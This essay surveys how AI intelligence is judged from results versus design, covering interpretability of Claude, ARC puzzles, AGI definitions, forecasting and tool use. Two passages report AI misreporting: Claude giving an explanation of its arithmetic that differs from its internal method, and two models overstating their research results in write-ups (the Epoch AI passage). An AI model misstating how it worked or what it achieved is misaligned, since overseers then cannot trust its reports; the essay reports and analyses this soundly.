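*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Anthropic's experiments on its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It had already chosen "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose each word as it went and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit" inside the network, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

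Language models can plan ahead, even though developers train them to predict the next piece of text. Inferring from this design that they don't was a natural mistake, and the same inference would have been wrong for Leela's chess network. Training specified only what the model should achieve, and the method developed as it trained.

The researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

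This is a problem for studies that rely on models' descriptions of their methods. Beger and colleagues found that the grids matched the stated rules in more than 90 per cent of the cases they examined. But carrying the one also gives 95, so a stated method can match a model's answer without being the method the model used.

Inspection found things here that a test of results would probably have missed, and changing the planned word gave strong evidence that the plan affected the line. But Anthropic says that its method captures only part of what happens inside the model, and that people need hours to analyze how the model handles a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers can currently test thousands of answers in that time.

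### Whether success is evidence of a method

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that no benchmark can show how a system succeeded. Inferring the method from the success, he says, is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because general intelligence is not the only thing that can produce right answers. He imagines developers who solve ARC by generating the possible grids and paying people to label each one with its transformation, in which case the model would only reproduce their labels.

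Success never proves which method a system used, but it can make one method more likely. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have a general method or a set of shortcuts, and that a general method would pass a new kind of test 90 per cent of the time and shortcuts 30 per cent. After one pass, the general method is three times as likely as the shortcuts. After passes on three unrelated tests, it is 27 times as likely. If the answers were in the training data, though, shortcuts might also pass 90 per cent of the time, and the passes would not favour either explanation.

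New and varied tests are therefore much better evidence than familiar ones. The same reasoning limits Roitblat's example. A full-sized ARC grid has 900 cells, each in one of ten colours, which allows 10⁹⁰⁰ grids, so labellers could cover only a tiny fraction of them. They would have to choose well which patterns to label, and the model would have to apply the labels to grids that nobody had seen.

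In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current AI systems are already generally intelligent. They say that general intelligence has no sharp boundary, but that people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't. We judge that other people have it from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. By the same standard, they argue, we already have more evidence about the best language models than we ask for from any individual person. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* sets out their case and some philosophers' replies.

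They answer several objections by treating abilities as capacities judged by their results. They answer the objection that language models lack world models by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They answer the objection that the models need far more data than children do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would disagree, since he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

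The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough stored list could give the same answers without any intelligence. His better point is that when we judge a person by her answers, we already know that she has a human brain and isn't reading them off a phone. Similarly, a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing fakes.

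How much we can infer from a result depends on our background knowledge. We can infer a lot about a student from a high mark in a law exam, partly because we know how students learn, but less about a model that has trained on thousands of old exam papers. Maudlin goes further and says that no performance alone could persuade him. The stored list doesn't justify this, because it shows only that success isn't proof. Shieber also calculated that the universe couldn't hold a list long enough for even a few minutes of conversation.

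Daniel Story, another commenter, found a weakness in how Chen and colleagues define general intelligence. They begin by describing it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, but when critics say that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, they call that requirement biased towards humans. It is hard to use human abilities as the standard and also reject a requirement for being based on them. Chen and colleagues could switch to Legg and Hutter's definition, as the commenter Kenny Easwaran recommends, but then they would have to decide how much weight to give each environment.

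Will Conner complains that they also dismiss too quickly the idea that a general intelligence must form its own goals. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. The dispute is mostly about what "general intelligence" means, but it matters for predicting what a system will do when nobody is instructing it.

How artificial general intelligence is defined can also have commercial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it. OpenAI's charter defines the term by results, as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The article also describes how people have repeatedly raised the standard for intelligence after a machine met the old one. Some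 of these changes were reasonable, since people had good grounds to think that chess required broad intelligence until Deep Blue showed that it didn't.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think it is a mistake to place AI on a single scale from below human level to above it. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with poor performance at others, and brilliant answers with mistakes that few people would make. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. They think any single number for it would depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

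Even very capable systems will make some mistakes on easy questions, so such a mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An excellent score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, also doesn't show that a system has the other abilities that usually go with that score in people.

Beger and colleagues' results for o3 fit this description well, since the model outscored people when the puzzles came as digits but got few right from pictures. KataGo's failure to recognize large rings of stones fits it too. Such unevenness is compatible with the finding that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, because those correlations describe differences between models. If every model were much worse at seeing than at writing, the better models could still be better at both, and the correlation would be just as strong. So the scores of similar models are a fair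 guide to how a new model will do, while the abilities of a person with the same exam mark are a poor guide.

People could use the first warning to excuse any failure. A model that fails at many unrelated easy tasks is failing in a wide range of environments, so it is less generally intelligent by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition. A tester therefore needs to know how common the strange mistakes are, which a collection of amusing examples can't show.

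### Forecasts from design

People also use results and design to forecast what future systems will do. In the 2022 debate on Aaronson's blog, Pinker based his doubts on how GPT-3 worked. He doubted that larger versions would stop making the silly mistakes that the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected. He thought huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model, and that better AI might need different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a way of reasoning with explicit statements. He expected "just better and better gadgets", each built for its own purpose, and no general intelligence.

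Pinker was mostly wrong about the mistakes. Kumar and colleagues suspect hidden disorder in language models, but even they admit that mistakes like GPT-3's sum about ducks and geese are harder to find in newer ones. Still, o3's trouble with pictures shows that odd failures hadn't disappeared by 2025. Pinker was also wrong to expect a separate gadget for each purpose. He had pointed out that nobody used GPT-3 to write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. In late 2025, Scientific American described systems that discuss science, build websites, translate speech and write a serviceable will.

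The most striking case is mathematics, where Aaronson had predicted that people would find out by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which is enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models had to write full proofs in ordinary language.

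Pinker could fairly reply that he doubted scale alone would be enough. Since 2022, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, and have rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers. But these changes mostly affect how the same kind of network learns and how long it works on a problem. They are very different from the separate store of knowledge and explicit reasoning that he suggested.

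Pinker's doubts about language models as accounts of human psychology have held up better. He pointed out that GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. A model can solve olympiad problems without helping us understand how children learn to talk, and Pinker had been careful to separate what models can do from whether they explain the human mind.

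Roitblat made a more specific prediction in 2025. Some problems need an insight, such as noticing that a domino on a chessboard always covers one square of each colour. He wrote that current models could repeat published insights, but couldn't solve such problems when nobody knew the answer. It is hard to say exactly which problems need insight, but olympiad problems are good candidates, and the models solved new ones without having learned the solutions in training. The organisers knew the answers, though, so the contest wasn't a full test of his claim. They had also stated each problem precisely, so his broader complaint that people do much of the work by giving models well-defined problems still has some force.

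Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by its results, but they also reason from design. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they suggest that ChatGPT relies on a vast number of shallow memorised patterns where a child would use deeper mental machinery. They wonder whether its architecture is "too shallow to support the 'spark' of generality". They say nobody knows whether a little more scale would be enough or whether it would take one new invention or four.

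This is consistent, since someone can judge intelligence by its results and still look inside an AI for clues about what it will do. They also say that their main argument about the dangers of AI doesn't depend on such clues, because people can recognize a danger without understanding its inner workings.

Yudkowsky has more reason than most to be cautious about arguments based on design. He has said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity systems needed before they began to generalise, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. Pinker, Roitblat and Yudkowsky disagree about a great deal, but all three overestimated how much special structure AI would need. However, three people are too small a sample of forecasters, and a design-based argument could still be right about some later obstacle.

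### Forecasts from trends

The alternative is to measure what AI can do and assume that it will keep improving at a similar rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the longest time horizon on its mostly software-based tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour, and that progress might have sped up in 2024.

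Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Over two years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 11 if it doubled every seven months, or 64 if it doubled every four. Anyone extending the trend therefore still has to decide how much weight to give the most recent models.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The largest underestimates came from the public and from superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies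 had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's own forecast shows how hard it is to turn a general trend into a prediction about one test. He was more optimistic than most, and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

People who took fast progress seriously did better in these results, but Todd compared groups of forecasters, not their methods. Company leaders could see their own models' unreleased results and knew how they had built them, so we can't tell from their success which kind of knowledge helped. And because AI improved unusually fast over this period, someone who always guessed high would have scored well without understanding AI.

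A trend also covers only the kinds of task that someone has measured. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two strong models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models hadn't seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

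Someone who had looked only at time horizons might have expected much more. The result gives some support to the view that current models are missing something important for original research. But the evidence is a test of results on one task, and the models' general design doesn't explain the gap very well. Both models are large networks that learned in broadly similar ways, yet one recovered more than seven times as much of the gain as the other.

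One plausible reason AI can reach gold-medal standard at a mathematical olympiad and still fail at this is that a model can check a proof step by step, while a new training method has to be tested in expensive experiments with noisy results. Developers can also reward a model millions of times for solving problems with checkable answers, but not for having good ideas about research. If this is right, knowing what a model was trained on helps predict where it will be weak, even when it doesn't show how fast the model will improve. McCoy and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict, correctly, that GPT-4 would count better when the answer was a common number.

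### Tools, memory and search around the model

Many AI systems now combine a language model with other software, such as tools for running code, searching the web or keeping notes between conversations. Each tool is a module in the ordinary sense, because someone can remove it and the model will work as before. A defender of the architecture view can cite these tools as evidence that organisation matters.

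The experiments by Beger and colleagues allow a direct comparison. With pictures of the puzzles, o3 got 5.6 per cent of the grids right without Python and 29.2 per cent with it, at the same setting for reasoning effort. It used image-processing code to make up for its poor vision, for example when it couldn't tell how many squares a grid had. With digits, Python didn't help any of the three models:

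| Model | Digits, without Python | Digits, with Python | Pictures, without Python | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

The value of an added part depends on what the rest of the system lacks and how well the network uses that part. All three models had Python, but only o3 gained much from it. A forecaster who knew only that a system could run code could have predicted fairly little about its performance.

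Memory may be a better example of a missing part. Yudkowsky and Soares mention chatbots' limited memory as one of the reasons ChatGPT seems less intelligent than a person. Developers can partly fix this by saving notes for the model to read later, much as people use calendars to help them remember. This fits both Beaudoin's account, which counts such aids as part of a person's thinking, and the capacity view, which would judge the model and its notes together.

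Parts added to AI models would be stronger evidence for a particular architecture if its defenders had said beforehand which parts AI would need and what it couldn't do without them. Pinker came close when he named a knowledge database and explicit reasoning, and web search does give models something like a database. But a general-purpose code runner isn't among LeCun's six modules or Sloman's layers. People who credit every successful addition to "architecture" are making a claim that no result could disprove.

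Some additions also make it less important to predict what the model will do. One example is Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians can rely on a proof that Lean accepts without knowing how often the model is wrong or whether it found the proof through deep understanding, a lucky guess or a long search. Epoch AI had no such automatic check for the two models' research reports, so people had to compare the claims with the experiments to discover that the claims were exaggerated.
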